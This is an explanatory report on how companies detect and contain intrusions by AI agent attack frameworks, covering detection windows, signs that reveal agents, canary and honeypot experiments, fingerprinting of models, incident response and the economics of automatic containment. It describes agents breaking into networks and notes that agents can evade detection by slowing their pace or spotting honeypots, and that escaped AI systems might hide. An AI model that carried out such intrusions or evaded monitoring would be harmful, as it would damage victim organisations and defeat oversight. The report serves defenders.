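The figures in this example are invented. An agent starts attacking a company at minute 0. The first sign, a burst of web requests, appears in a log at minute 10. The agent gains privileged access at minute 180, in line with the FBI's three-hour figure. If the company aims to contain the intruder before then, the detection window is 170 minutes.

| Step | Minutes | Minutes since the first sign |
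| --- | --- | --- |
| Log delay: the log reaches the monitoring system | 5 | 5 |
| Waiting: the alert sits in a queue | 40 | 45 |
| Triage: an analyst works out what it means | 30 | 75 |
| Decision: somebody with authority approves action | 60 | 135 |
| Containment: the team isolates the machine | 20 | 155 |

The company succeeds with 15 minutes to spare.

Now suppose six such alerts reach one analyst together, all from intruders moving at the same speed. They could come from six customers of a firm that monitors other companies' networks, which is plausible when one controller attacks hundreds of organisations. The analyst handles one alert at a time, so each waits 30 minutes longer than the one before. The analyst stops the first intruder in time but contains the second 185 minutes after the first sign, which is already too late, and the sixth after 305 minutes, which is 135 minutes too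 late. Five of the six intruders gain privileged access because their alerts had to wait.

Simultaneous intrusions can therefore matter as much as fast ones. Waiting in the queue harms the sixth customer as much as a lone intruder who gains privileged access only 20 minutes after the first sign of the intrusion.

Hiring more analysts is expensive because, with only 15 minutes to spare, each alert needs its own analyst. Cutting the decision from 60 minutes to 10 would cost less and let one analyst save three of the six customers, with response times of 105, 135 and 165 minutes.

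Automatic containment changes the result much more. A company decides in advance which signs allow software to isolate a machine. The log delay is still five minutes, but the software needs only about two more, so the response takes about seven. The software can also handle all six alerts at once. It will sometimes isolate a machine that nobody has attacked, which limits how widely a company can use automatic containment.

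### Windows of minutes

In real intrusions, defenders can have much less than 170 minutes. *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, by Tracebit, which sells decoys, cites two durations from Google's October guide. An attacker took about four hours to get from one compromised account to extensive control of the victim's systems, and on one occasion only 15 minutes. The 155-minute response would have been fast enough in the four-hour case if the first sign came early, but far too slow in the 15-minute case. Both durations start from the compromised account, so earlier reconnaissance may have given the defenders some extra time.

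Booz Allen's *Rewiring Cyber for AI Speed* gives a more extreme comparison from the consultancy's own simulations. A traditional security team took 45 minutes to get from an alert to approval for action, while the automated attackers took control of the whole Windows domain, the network's central system of accounts, in six minutes. Booz Allen's defenders were far too late, even though they were almost three times as fast as those in the invented example, who took 130 minutes for the same steps. The example's seven-minute automatic response could also have been too slow.

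Booz Allen sells services for this problem. The speed of a simulated attack also depends heavily on how well the simulated network is protected, so the six minutes are a useful warning about what can happen but not a forecast of how quickly an attack on an ordinary company would proceed.

### Signs of an agent at work

Agents mostly run the same tools as human intruders, so defenders can't tell from a familiar scanner in a log whether a person or an agent ran it. How the tools are used can reveal more. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns that the security company Palo Alto Networks tracked, in which agents used standard tools but left distinct traces of how they worked.

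The most obvious trace is a burst of activity. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* reports more than 270 commands in an hour, nearly seven times the 40 that Meyers gave as the usual upper end for a person. Huntress monitors its customers' machines, so its figure probably describes a single victim and is easier to interpret than CrowdStrike's 1,500 commands an hour, which may cover all the activity from one controller. Huntress' figure suggests that an agent can be several times as active as a person on one network, but it doesn't support the claim that an agent is 37 times as active.

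Agents also try many techniques in quick succession. In the campaigns that McCarthy and Ramati describe, the same operator's agents tried stolen cloud keys, public sign-up pages, password resets and openly accessible storage in parallel at many organisations. One person would have trouble doing that by hand, but it is easy for a framework whose planner gives each idea to a separate worker and makes a new plan when one fails.

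Agents sometimes do strange things. In one case from Google's guide, relayed by Tracebit, an agent used an application's notification feature to email more than 1,300 of the victim's users. Few companies have a detection rule for that, but an employee might well report it.

Other signs point to a particular tool. Huntress and Wiz both found task numbers that ARTEX had leaked into its work, and Wiz also found accounts and resources whose names described them as part of a penetration test. Trent's list of markers from CrowdStrike's research includes folders and cloud roles named after a shortened form of "ARTEX". An analyst who finds one of these can skip most of the triage, because ordinary employees have no reason to create them.

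Fingerprints go out of date. ARTEX has hundreds of forks, according to McCarthy and Ramati, and a fork's developer may change any of the details a fingerprint relies on. Forks can also spread quickly. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) found that AntiFox, a fork of ARTEX, grew from a handful of exposed copies to around 200 in about a week in November. IP addresses go out of date even faster. In the campaign that Wiz followed most closely, nearly every request came from a new address, so blocking known addresses would have achieved very little.

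| Sign | Where it comes from | Would it survive a new version of the tool? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bursts of requests or commands | Software runs the next step without waiting for a person | Usually, although the pace can vary |
| Many techniques in quick succession | A planner hands out tasks and changes course after failures | Probably |
| Contact with decoys | Agents explore widely and can't easily tell what is real | Probably |
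| Task numbers, labels and folder names | Choices made by the tool's developer | Often not |
| Internet addresses | The attacker's connection at that moment | Not a property of the tool, and some last for a single request |

Trent also suggests looking for the huge volume of text that agents exchange with their language model. Most victims would never see this traffic, because it travels between the attacker's controller and the model provider. Looking for it could help a company whose own AI account or cloud servers the attackers are using to run the model.

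### Why agents touch decoys

A decoy can be a whole machine, called a honeypot, or something smaller, such as a password that opens nothing. Security companies often call the smaller kind a canary. Employees have no reason to use a decoy, so almost any contact with one deserves an alert.

Decoys are well suited to detecting AI agents because agents search so widely. In one ARTEX session that Tracebit shows, the framework had tested 248 of the 349 systems and resources on its list, and the planner had created a task to review the rest. If three of those 349 were decoys that looked like everything else, an intruder who tested 248 at random would have a 98% chance of touching at least one. A person who had a good idea where to look and tested only ten would have about an 8% chance.

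#### Tracebit's 59 runs

Tracebit measured how much time defenders have in a copy of a company's cloud environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS). The researchers gave agents running on AntiFox an account with limited permissions. The agents could meet their objective by gaining more permissions or accessing protected data.

Besides the canaries, the researchers planted nine traps meant to mislead the agents. One was a fake penetration test report that described resources with real weaknesses as honeypots. The researchers tested six language models, with nine or ten runs each, and measured all times from the start of each run.

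| Model | Median time to first canary | Runs that reached an objective | Median time to objective in those runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
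| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | None |

The agents touched a canary in all 59 runs. For the five models that reached an objective, the gap between the median time to touch a canary and the median time to reach an objective ranges from about 11 to about 46 minutes. These gaps only roughly estimate the detection window, because the two medians cover different sets of runs and some of the objective medians come from a single run. The conclusion is still fairly robust, since a seven-minute response would be fast enough for every gap and a 155-minute response would be much too slow for any of them.

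A canary alert also shortens the response. It shows which account touched the decoy, so triage might take five minutes instead of 30, and the alert could go straight to the front of the queue. Those two changes would cut the response in the invented example from 155 minutes to 90. That is still too slow, mainly because the company takes an hour to authorise action.

The traps probably helped too. The agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 earlier runs with neither canaries nor traps, but in only 11 of 59 runs with both. An attacker in a company with canaries but no traps might therefore get further, and perhaps faster, than these agents did. Tracebit built the environment and the decoys, and it has a commercial interest in good results. The agents started with an account, so the experiment covers only what happens after the break-in.

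### Decoys on the open internet

Tracebit's experiment shows how agents behave in a test. Decoys on the internet record real attacks, but it is harder to tell what is carrying them out.

AWS runs a worldwide network of decoys called MadPot. It set up one decoy to look like a server that gives AI models access to outside tools, according to *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026). The tools were fake, and one appeared to hand out cloud credentials.

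A visitor asked for the list of tools and chose that one within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions. Within ten seconds it had tried the decoy credentials and opened a second connection. It then performed 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error, and tried five ways to extract the synthetic data, switching when one failed. That is about 444 actions an hour at a single target, though an action may not be equivalent to one of Huntress's commands.

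AWS had only moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous agent. The visitor was too fast to be a person typing, but AWS acknowledged that a carefully written script could be just as fast. The visitor also understood tools it had never seen before, which is better evidence because a fixed script normally couldn't do that.

The first ten seconds matter most for defenders. If the decoy credentials had triggered automatic containment seven minutes later, the visitor would have completed about 53 of its 94 actions, assuming a steady pace. An analyst who reached the alert after 40 minutes would have found the intrusion already over.

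Press coverage of this case also describes a large increase in attacks. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) reports that attempts against AI systems rose by about 800% in six months. Faisal gives the underlying numbers, 680,000 attempts in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third. These are attacks on AI software, and the numbers don't show that AI agents carried them out. AWS also found that the median time before an exploit for AI software reached a new decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. This doesn't show that AI agents were responsible either, but it does show how soon a newly connected AI server needs monitoring.

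Another set of MadPot records contains stronger evidence of agents. Amazon's Moses writes that, between 3 October and 5 November, ARTEX agents sent the decoys requests containing the operating memory of real campaigns. An agent has to send its history to a language model at every step, so some of these decoys were probably posing as AI services. If so, the attackers had connected their own agents to a model that Amazon was watching, and Amazon captured something close to the transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered from a controller.

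Decoys can also record attacks that no detection rule covers. On 17 October, MadPot captured an attempt to exploit the PHP vulnerabilities, four days before their public disclosure. However, recording an attack is easier than recognising it, and Amazon may have understood what it had captured only after the disclosure.

Shadowserver also runs decoy systems, or honeypots. Between 9 and 23 November, they recorded more than 10,000 events from more than 80 addresses known to be running attack frameworks, a modest average of roughly nine events a day per address. The count excludes agents that reach the honeypots from an address other than the framework's own, so it would miss most of the campaign that Wiz followed. It may also include traffic from people using other tools on the same servers.

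### Identifying the agent behind an attack

Defenders who can tell which model and framework are attacking them can link attacks on different victims and test their defences against the same software. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services to identify the model and framework. An attacker has to do something revealing before it gets the credentials it wants. For example, one decoy releases them only after the attacker writes a record explaining a change to the system.

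Different models write such records differently. The researchers compared the records' wording and organisation with samples from 15 known models, and also used the model's name when the agent gave it. They identified the right model about 90% of the time, against 7% for random guessing. In a separate test, they correctly identified which of four frameworks was in use in 92% of runs, based on how it ran commands, such as how long it waited for a reply.

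The researchers then told six models to give a false name. The names became much less useful for identifying the models, but the writing still helped. This supports the view that signs that come from how an agent works last longer than labels, although a model the researchers had no samples of would be harder to identify.

*Stinging the Swarm* (2026) tested decoys for industrial equipment against 2,400 attacking agents. A gate in front of the real controllers assessed every request within milliseconds and sent suspicious agents to a copy of the plant, where they could continue without doing harm. The researchers divided the agents into four groups of 600, from those that made no effort to hide to those with a trained cover story.

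The quiet agents attacked most persistently, and their actions in the copy revealed them. Talkative agents often identified themselves on a diagnostic form before the gate redirected them. Only agents that both said little and attacked little avoided detection by both methods, and the researchers considered that group low-yield.

If the gate catches an agent early, redirecting it to a copy of the real machine gives people as long as they need to investigate, even if the agent reaches its objective in the copy. A mistake could be serious, though, because legitimate commands might go to the copy instead of the real machine.

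The researchers in these studies set up the attackers themselves, and real attackers may adapt. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which one attacking agent identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when it was told what to look for, compared with 19% when it wasn't. Widely available decoys may therefore lose some of their value as attackers learn about them.

### Whether noise helps defenders

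Security companies broadly agree that today's agents are noisy. McCarthy and Ramati call the attacks "far from stealthy" and report that Wiz's ordinary detection rules caught them without needing to recognise ARTEX. If agents were this noisy everywhere, they might make defenders' work easier, because a patient human spy can leave almost no trace.

But, as Tracebit puts it, "loud is different from caught". In one intrusion from Google's guide, an agent generated 240 log events while trying to get from a database to control of the server. An analyst who spent one minute on each event would need four hours, which is longer than the detection window in the invented example. Those events would also be mixed in with other network activity from the same time.

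Grouping the 240 events into one alert would solve much of that problem for a single intrusion, but it wouldn't help with six intrusions at once. The queues also appear to be growing. McCarthy and Ramati report that requests for help from Wiz's incident responders have tripled, and they see the same trend across the industry. Vehent says the cost of attacking each additional target keeps falling, while the cost of investigating each additional alert has stayed the same.

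Some agent activity isn't noisy, which fits the Amazon executives' view, reported by DiMolfetta on 1 December, that attackers can blend in. Wiz's findings are compatible with this, because one intrusion can include both conspicuous activity, such as guessing thousands of passwords, and activity that looks much like an administrator's routine work, such as signing in once with an administrator's stolen password and listing the company's servers. The ConnectWise attackers had a similar advantage, since they signed in as an application that customers already trusted.

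The South Korean breaches are a good example of quiet work at high volume. Vehent points out that the attackers sent correctly formed queries to services built to answer them, and that no single request looked abnormal. The breach became visible only through a combination of weak signs:

- one session opened an unusual number of different records
- the record numbers changed in a systematic way
- sensitive details came back in bulk
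- the same kind of query arrived from many changing addresses at once

Combining weak signs can greatly reduce false alarms. If each of the four appeared in 5% of legitimate sessions, and they were independent, all four would appear together in only one legitimate session in 160,000. In practice they aren't independent, so the real rate of false alarms would be much higher. An accountant exporting a year's invoices, for example, might trigger the first three together. The company also has to wait for enough signs to accumulate, which uses up part of the window.

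Attackers could also slow down. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control, reports interviews with three experts in cybersecurity and AI safety. All three doubted that timing could reliably distinguish an autonomous system, because the system can change its tempo. One added that an agent with plenty of time might unintentionally look human by dividing a large task into ordinary steps. Three interviews are not much evidence, but the argument doesn't need many, because operators can choose how fast an agent works, even if no person could type 270 commands an hour.

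An attacker who slows down gives defenders more time to respond. If the agent in the invented example took four times as long to get from the first sign to privileged access, the window would grow from 170 minutes to 680, and one analyst could deal with all six alerts in time. But the extra time doesn't help if the slower activity looks normal and the first sign no longer sets off an alert. An operator with many targets may not mind the delay, since agents can work slowly on each of them and still cover a large number in a week.

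An agent's speed affects decoys less than it affects rules that count requests, because touching a fake password sets off the same alert whether the agent found it in two minutes or two weeks. To touch fewer decoys, an agent would have to explore less, so it would find fewer of the forgotten portals and old passwords that make these frameworks effective.

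## Incident response when the attacker is automated

Once defenders notice an intrusion, they have to contain it before the detection window closes and then remove the intruder completely. The steps are much the same whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent, but an agent leaves less time to make decisions, so defenders have to make more of them in advance.

### What Mandiant, Cisco Talos and CISA recommend

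EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) reports that Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant compared agentic frameworks with Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, penetration testing tools that attackers had adopted. If the comparison is right, much of the older incident response advice still applies.

In its 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, refers defenders to the guide and gives concrete advice of its own. By then, CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. The Mandiant advice below comes from its *M-Trends* survey, which is based on intrusions from 2025, before ARTEX existed, so Mandiant didn't write the advice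 with these agents in mind.

#### Reducing what is exposed

CISA recommends five measures to take before an intrusion:

- remove systems from the internet where possible
- install patches promptly, starting with the most dangerous flaws
- require phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, a login with a second proof, such as a hardware key, that a fake login page can't capture
- give each account and program only the rights it needs
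- divide the network into segments, so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the others

At the freight company, a patch would have closed the flaw in the supplier portal. Segmentation could have stopped the portal's server from connecting to the file server, and a hardware key would have made the administrator's password useless on its own. An agent blocked by one of these measures would have looked for another route, so the company would be safer with all three. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CISA also considers none of its measures sufficient alone.

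To protect against ransomware, Mandiant also recommends the strictest access rules for the software that manages a company's virtual machines, because an intruder who controls it can disable every machine at once. It advises keeping backups separate from the network's central account system, in storage that nobody can alter.

#### Containing quickly and removing the intruder

Cisco Talos emphasises containment and a tested response plan. It also thinks AI can help defenders respond faster and to more attacks at once. CISA says organisations should approve and test containment actions in advance, name the people who may carry them out, and rehearse for situations such as a stolen identity or leaked credentials.

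CISA wants teams to practise copying disks, files and memory quickly, because responders need that evidence to find out where the intruder has been and remove them completely. Mandiant recommends keeping logs well beyond the usual 90 days. In the longest intrusions of 2025, companies with only 90 days of logs had no record of how the intruder got in.

### A response step by step

Mandiant's *The Defender's Advantage*, a general handbook, covers triage, investigation, remediation and lessons learned, in that order. Another edition divides remediation into containment, eradication and security enhancement. When the attacker is an AI agent, some containment may have to begin before triage is complete.

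#### Confirm and contain

Analysts still have to find out whether an alert is real, and this step is much the same for a human intruder as for an AI agent, but they may have only minutes to do it. Mandiant already advises treating a routine malware alert as a sign that a second criminal group is about to arrive, and dealing with it before that group starts work. An agent can continue the intrusion itself, without handing it off to another group.

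Companies also hire people to test their defences with tools like ARTEX, so an apparent intrusion may be an authorised test. An up-to-date list of authorised tests would let the analyst check quickly. The intruder's own description of the activity doesn't help, since attackers may also call their work a penetration test.

Isolating a machine blocks commands from the attacker's server, whether the attacker is a person or an agent. A person who loses access to the freight company's supplier portal may then need hours to find another way in, but ARTEX's planner can immediately assign a worker to the next weakness its agents have recorded in the graph.

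If the company isolates the portal at 14:00 and disables the stolen account at 15:00, the agent has an hour to use the account elsewhere. It is better to cut off the machine, the account and any open sessions at the same time.

Responders sometimes watch an intruder for days before acting, so that they can find every foothold and remove them all at once. Waiting can make sense when a spy has been reading mail for four months, but it is much riskier when an AI agent might copy the customer records within the hour. In that case the company usually has to contain what it can see, knowing that it may have missed something.

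#### Determine the scope

Several agents working in parallel can make one intrusion look like several. In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Unit 42, the response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a ransomware case it investigated in which each agent attacked a different layer of the victim's defences. Unit 42 estimates that the same work would normally take people about two weeks. During the ransom negotiations, the attacker told Unit 42 that the attack had used leading AI models and attack frameworks, but the attacker had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

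Fidelis Security, which sells detection software, draws a lesson from a September intrusion that seems to be the same case. The agents worked on systems whose alerts a security team would normally treat as unrelated. At the freight company, failed logins on the mail server might go to one analyst and a strange database query to another, and each might close the alert as minor. Analysts would reduce that risk by comparing alerts from the same hour before closing any.

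The investigation hasn't changed much. Analysts still reconstruct a timeline from logs and the affected machines. Isolating a machine is usually better than switching it off, because switching it off erases its memory, which may contain traces of the intruder.

The incident may also extend beyond the company. If the intruder came through a supplier, as in the ConnectWise campaign, cleaning the company's own machines leaves the supplier's access open. The intruder may also use the company to reach its customers, and warning them is more urgent when one controller can work on 200 organisations. Another victim may already have found traces that would save the company hours of searching.

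#### Revoke credentials and rebuild

The company has to replace every password and key the intruder could have read, including those nobody has seen it use. Replacing only some of them is more dangerous when the attacker uses agents, because agents can quickly test a large collection of stolen credentials.

If 60 credentials are exposed and replacing each by hand takes ten minutes, replacing them all takes ten hours, and the agent can use the remaining ones in the meantime. A script can revoke all 60 at once, but every program that depends on them then stops working until it gets a new credential.

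Changing passwords may not be enough, because Mandiant found attackers collecting session cookies and long-lived access tokens, which can keep working after a password change. The breached company also has to contain the intruder before changing passwords, or the intruder may steal the new ones too.

Rebuilding is the part of the response that automation changes least. The company reinstalls affected systems from clean copies and checks that its backups don't contain the intruder's web shell. Restarting a machine isn't enough, because Mandiant found backdoors on network devices such as routers that routinely survived both restarts and standard clean-up. The company must also patch the supplier portal before reconnecting it. This was always good practice, but it matters more now because an agent that is still trying the address could exploit the old flaw again within minutes.

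#### Watch for a return

A human intruder may lose interest after being thrown out, but an operator using an agent can try again with little effort, and the controller may still hold a map of the company's systems and weaknesses. The company can make that map out of date by retiring old systems and replacing credentials. It should also keep the logs from the first intrusion, so that analysts can recognise the same methods if they reappear six months later.

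### When software should act without asking

Florian Roth, who heads research at the security company Nextron Systems, points out in Zorz's article that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline takes an hour. Pre-approval removes most of that hour because the company has already decided which alerts justify which actions, on which machines, and who can reverse them.

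Under CISA's advice, people carry out pre-approved actions. Automatic containment lets software carry them out instead, and some of those actions will be mistakes.

The company can decide when that is worthwhile by comparing two expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *C* the cost of a wrongful isolation and *L* the loss that isolation would prevent. Isolating the machine has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, because the isolation is wrongful only if the alert is false. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Isolation is the better choice when

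*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose an intrusion would cost the freight company $2 million. Wrongly isolating an office's laptops costs $20,000 in lost work, so the threshold is 20,000 / 2,020,000, or about 1%. Wrongly stopping the system that dispatches its lorries costs $1 million, which raises the threshold to one third.

Suppose one in 20 alerts of a certain type is real. For each real intrusion, the company would wrongly isolate laptops 19 times, which would cost $380,000 in total but prevent a $2 million loss. Wrongly isolating the dispatch system 19 times would cost $19 million. Software can therefore isolate laptops on weak evidence, but production systems need much stronger evidence or a cheaper form of containment.

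#### How the attacker's speed changes the rule

The formula compares acting now with not acting at all, but a company can often wait for an analyst. If the analyst needs an hour and always reaches the right answer, waiting is harmful only if the intruder reaches the objective within that hour. If the probability of that is *q*, the threshold for acting immediately becomes *C* / (*C* + *qL*).

| What the software would isolate | Slow intruder (*q* = 5%) | Fast intruder (*q* = 90%) | Nobody available to investigate (*q* = 100%) |
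| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office laptops (*C* = $20,000) | 17% | 1.1% | 1% |
| Dispatch system (*C* = $1 million) | 91% | 36% | 33% |

The company should let an analyst check almost every alert about the dispatch system when the intruder is slow, but if the intruder is fast, it should stop the system even when the alert is slightly more likely to be false than real. Most managers would find stopping it on such an alert very hard to accept, so it helps to agree on this before an intrusion.

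A cheaper action can make the choice easier. The company might block the dispatch system's internet connections but keep it running internally. If an unnecessary block cost $50,000 and a justified one prevented $1.5 million of the loss, the threshold in the simple formula would fall from 33% to about 3%.

#### The price of automatic containment

The formula treats each alert separately, so it can underestimate the disruption that automatic containment causes. A faulty detection rule might isolate 500 laptops on the same morning and leave nobody able to take orders. An intruder could also set off alerts deliberately to make the company shut down its own machines. Limiting how many machines the software may isolate in an hour reduces both risks, but it would also slow the response to a real intrusion on hundreds of machines.

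People may also stop trusting the software. Fortune (2026) quotes a user of Anthropic's Mythos model who considered it a significant advantage for defenders, but only when experienced engineers worked with it. Without such engineers, he said, even the most advanced systems produced so many false alarms that developers stopped believing the alarms. Employees who lose access to their laptops every month because of false alarms will probably demand exceptions, and an intruder can exploit each one.

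The company also has to estimate *p*. If three of the last 200 alerts of a certain type were real, the estimate is 1.5%, just above the 1% threshold for laptops in the simple formula. Three cases are too few to be confident that the true figure is above 1%.

### Responders at capacity

Many companies plan to call outside specialists when they discover an intrusion. According to EconoTimes, executives at Mandiant, CrowdStrike and the consultancy Kroll said in a 9 November NBC News report that some organisations seeking emergency help had been turned away, though NBC gave no count. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, told NBC that demand had accelerated over the previous two months, after an already busy year.

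The best figures come from a Reuters survey of 16 response, technology and insurance firms, which Claims Journal republished as *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Most of the firms reported large increases in October, though they counted different things.

| Firm | Change in October 2026 | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GuidePoint Security | Five times as many calls from regular customers for response teams | No period given |
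| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks | A year earlier |
| Cisco | More than twice as many incidents | Its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% | A year earlier |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% | A year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, but no rise in severe incidents | A year earlier |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% | A year earlier |
| Sophos | No change in incidents, but 23% more billable hours | A year earlier |
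| Huntress | No change in incidents | A year earlier |

Guy Segal, the chief executive of Sygnia, told Reuters that on 29 October his company turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. He didn't say how many that was. Rejections can rise much faster than demand. For example, a firm that can handle 20 cases a month and usually gets 18 turns nobody away, but if demand rises by half, to 27, it has to reject seven.

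Each incident also appears to require more work. Troy Bettencourt, who leads incident response at Palo Alto Networks, told Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, that investigations that one consultant could once handle now need teams of five to 20. If that were typical, the industry would run out of people even if the number of intrusions stayed the same. Sophos's figures suggest a much smaller change, about 23% more hours per incident.

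Responders also find it harder to share work with other firms. Sabin reports that even Palo Alto's subcontractors were fully booked. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Greg Davison spent a weekend taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks and found that the response firms he called for help were at capacity.

It is much less certain how much of this work AI agents caused. EconoTimes notes that the capacity reports don't show that AI explains the workload. Part of October's work came from the PHP vulnerabilities, which kept teams busy even where nobody had broken in. Samantha Lewis told Sabin that her team at the security company Armadin spent days testing hundreds of supposed exploits. AI contributed to that work too, because researchers had used it to find the vulnerabilities. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told Reuters that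 he was wary of the claim that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders.

These firms also benefit when customers worry about getting help, because worried customers buy retainers, which are contracts for emergency help. But firms lose revenue when they turn away paying victims, and the firms that reported no increase had the same incentive to report one.

A retainer with an incident response firm doesn't necessarily solve the problem. According to EconoTimes, the insurance broker Marsh said that clients with a retainer may get priority, but that a firm's place on an insurer's approved list doesn't guarantee it will have capacity. A company without a retainer gets whatever help is available. Companies therefore need to be able to do the first containment themselves and leave specialists to determine the scope and clean up.

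Segal told Reuters that one American victim agreed to pay a ransom, but the gang replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity. If this case is representative, AI agents have sped up break-ins much more than ransom negotiations.

### Whether defenders need agents of their own

*Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reports that researchers at Palo Alto Networks warned that security teams must make structural changes to handle the workload. Security specialists disagree about which changes matter most.

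Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* argues that if attackers use agents for 90% of an attack, defenders must use them for 90% of triage, investigation, remediation and the search for hidden intruders. The two percentages need not match, because an attacker has to complete a series of steps and a defender may be able to stop the attack at one of them, perhaps with a patch.

The company's better argument is that a prepared script speeds up the response it was written for but may be useless when something unexpected happens. The same limitation gives attackers a reason to use agents instead of scripts. An agent could help responders most in determining an intrusion's scope, because an analyst has to follow a different trail each time. The shortage of responders also supports the company's case. Lewis told Sabin that the number of people needed to defend against these attacks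 was becoming "entirely untenable".

The other side argues that if agents exploit the same flaws as people, fixing those flaws should stop both. CISA says that agentic frameworks change only the speed and scale of attacks, not attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) similarly describes six groups that used ARTEX to accelerate their existing work. Most of Storm-0940's targeting failed, although Microsoft's figures don't show how many of those failures were due to good basic security.

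Roth goes further and recommends "defensive minimalism", his term for cutting what outsiders can reach down to what people need for their jobs. Zorz explains that Roth thinks it is practical for agents to examine even an ordinary company's forgotten web addresses and archived copies of its website. The freight company, for example, might let only registered suppliers connect to its portal.

Basic measures have limits. Patching couldn't help during the four days when attackers were trying the PHP flaws before the public knew about them. Multifactor authentication protects people's logins but often doesn't protect the keys that programs use, and the ConnectWise attackers used such keys to get in. A company can't remove a forgotten server until somebody finds it.

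Nearly everyone in this dispute sells something.

| Who | What they recommend | What they or their employer sell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Palo Alto Networks | AI agents for most security work | Security software and incident response |
| Cisco Talos | Containment and a tested plan, with help from AI | Security products and incident response |
| Mandiant | Strict access rules, protected backups and longer logs, with help from AI | Consulting and Google's security products |
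| Florian Roth | Less for attackers to reach | Software that looks for traces of intruders |
| CISA | Less exposure, prompt patching, strong authentication and segmentation | Nothing |

Roth's argument that detection isn't enough is slightly more persuasive because his employer sells detection. CISA has no product to promote, but its advice isn't a test of the alternative. No public study seems to compare similar companies with and without defensive agents.

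Microsoft is on both sides of the dispute. Four days after Microsoft published a post on how attackers use ARTEX, *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) promoted an AI product that turns an article about a threat into checks for exposed systems, detection rules and a prioritized list of fixes. Much of that is basic security work done by software, so the two remedies overlap more than the dispute suggests.

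Patching and segmentation, fixed-rule automation, and AI agents help with different parts of the problem. In the invented example with six simultaneous alerts, a faster decision let one analyst stop three of the intruders. If patching and segmentation prevented three of the six intrusions, the same analyst could contain the rest without an AI agent. If each intruder needed only 15 minutes, the analyst would be too late, but software following a fixed rule could still isolate the machines in time. An agent would be more useful afterwards, when the company has to find out what else the intruder reached and every response firm it calls is busy.
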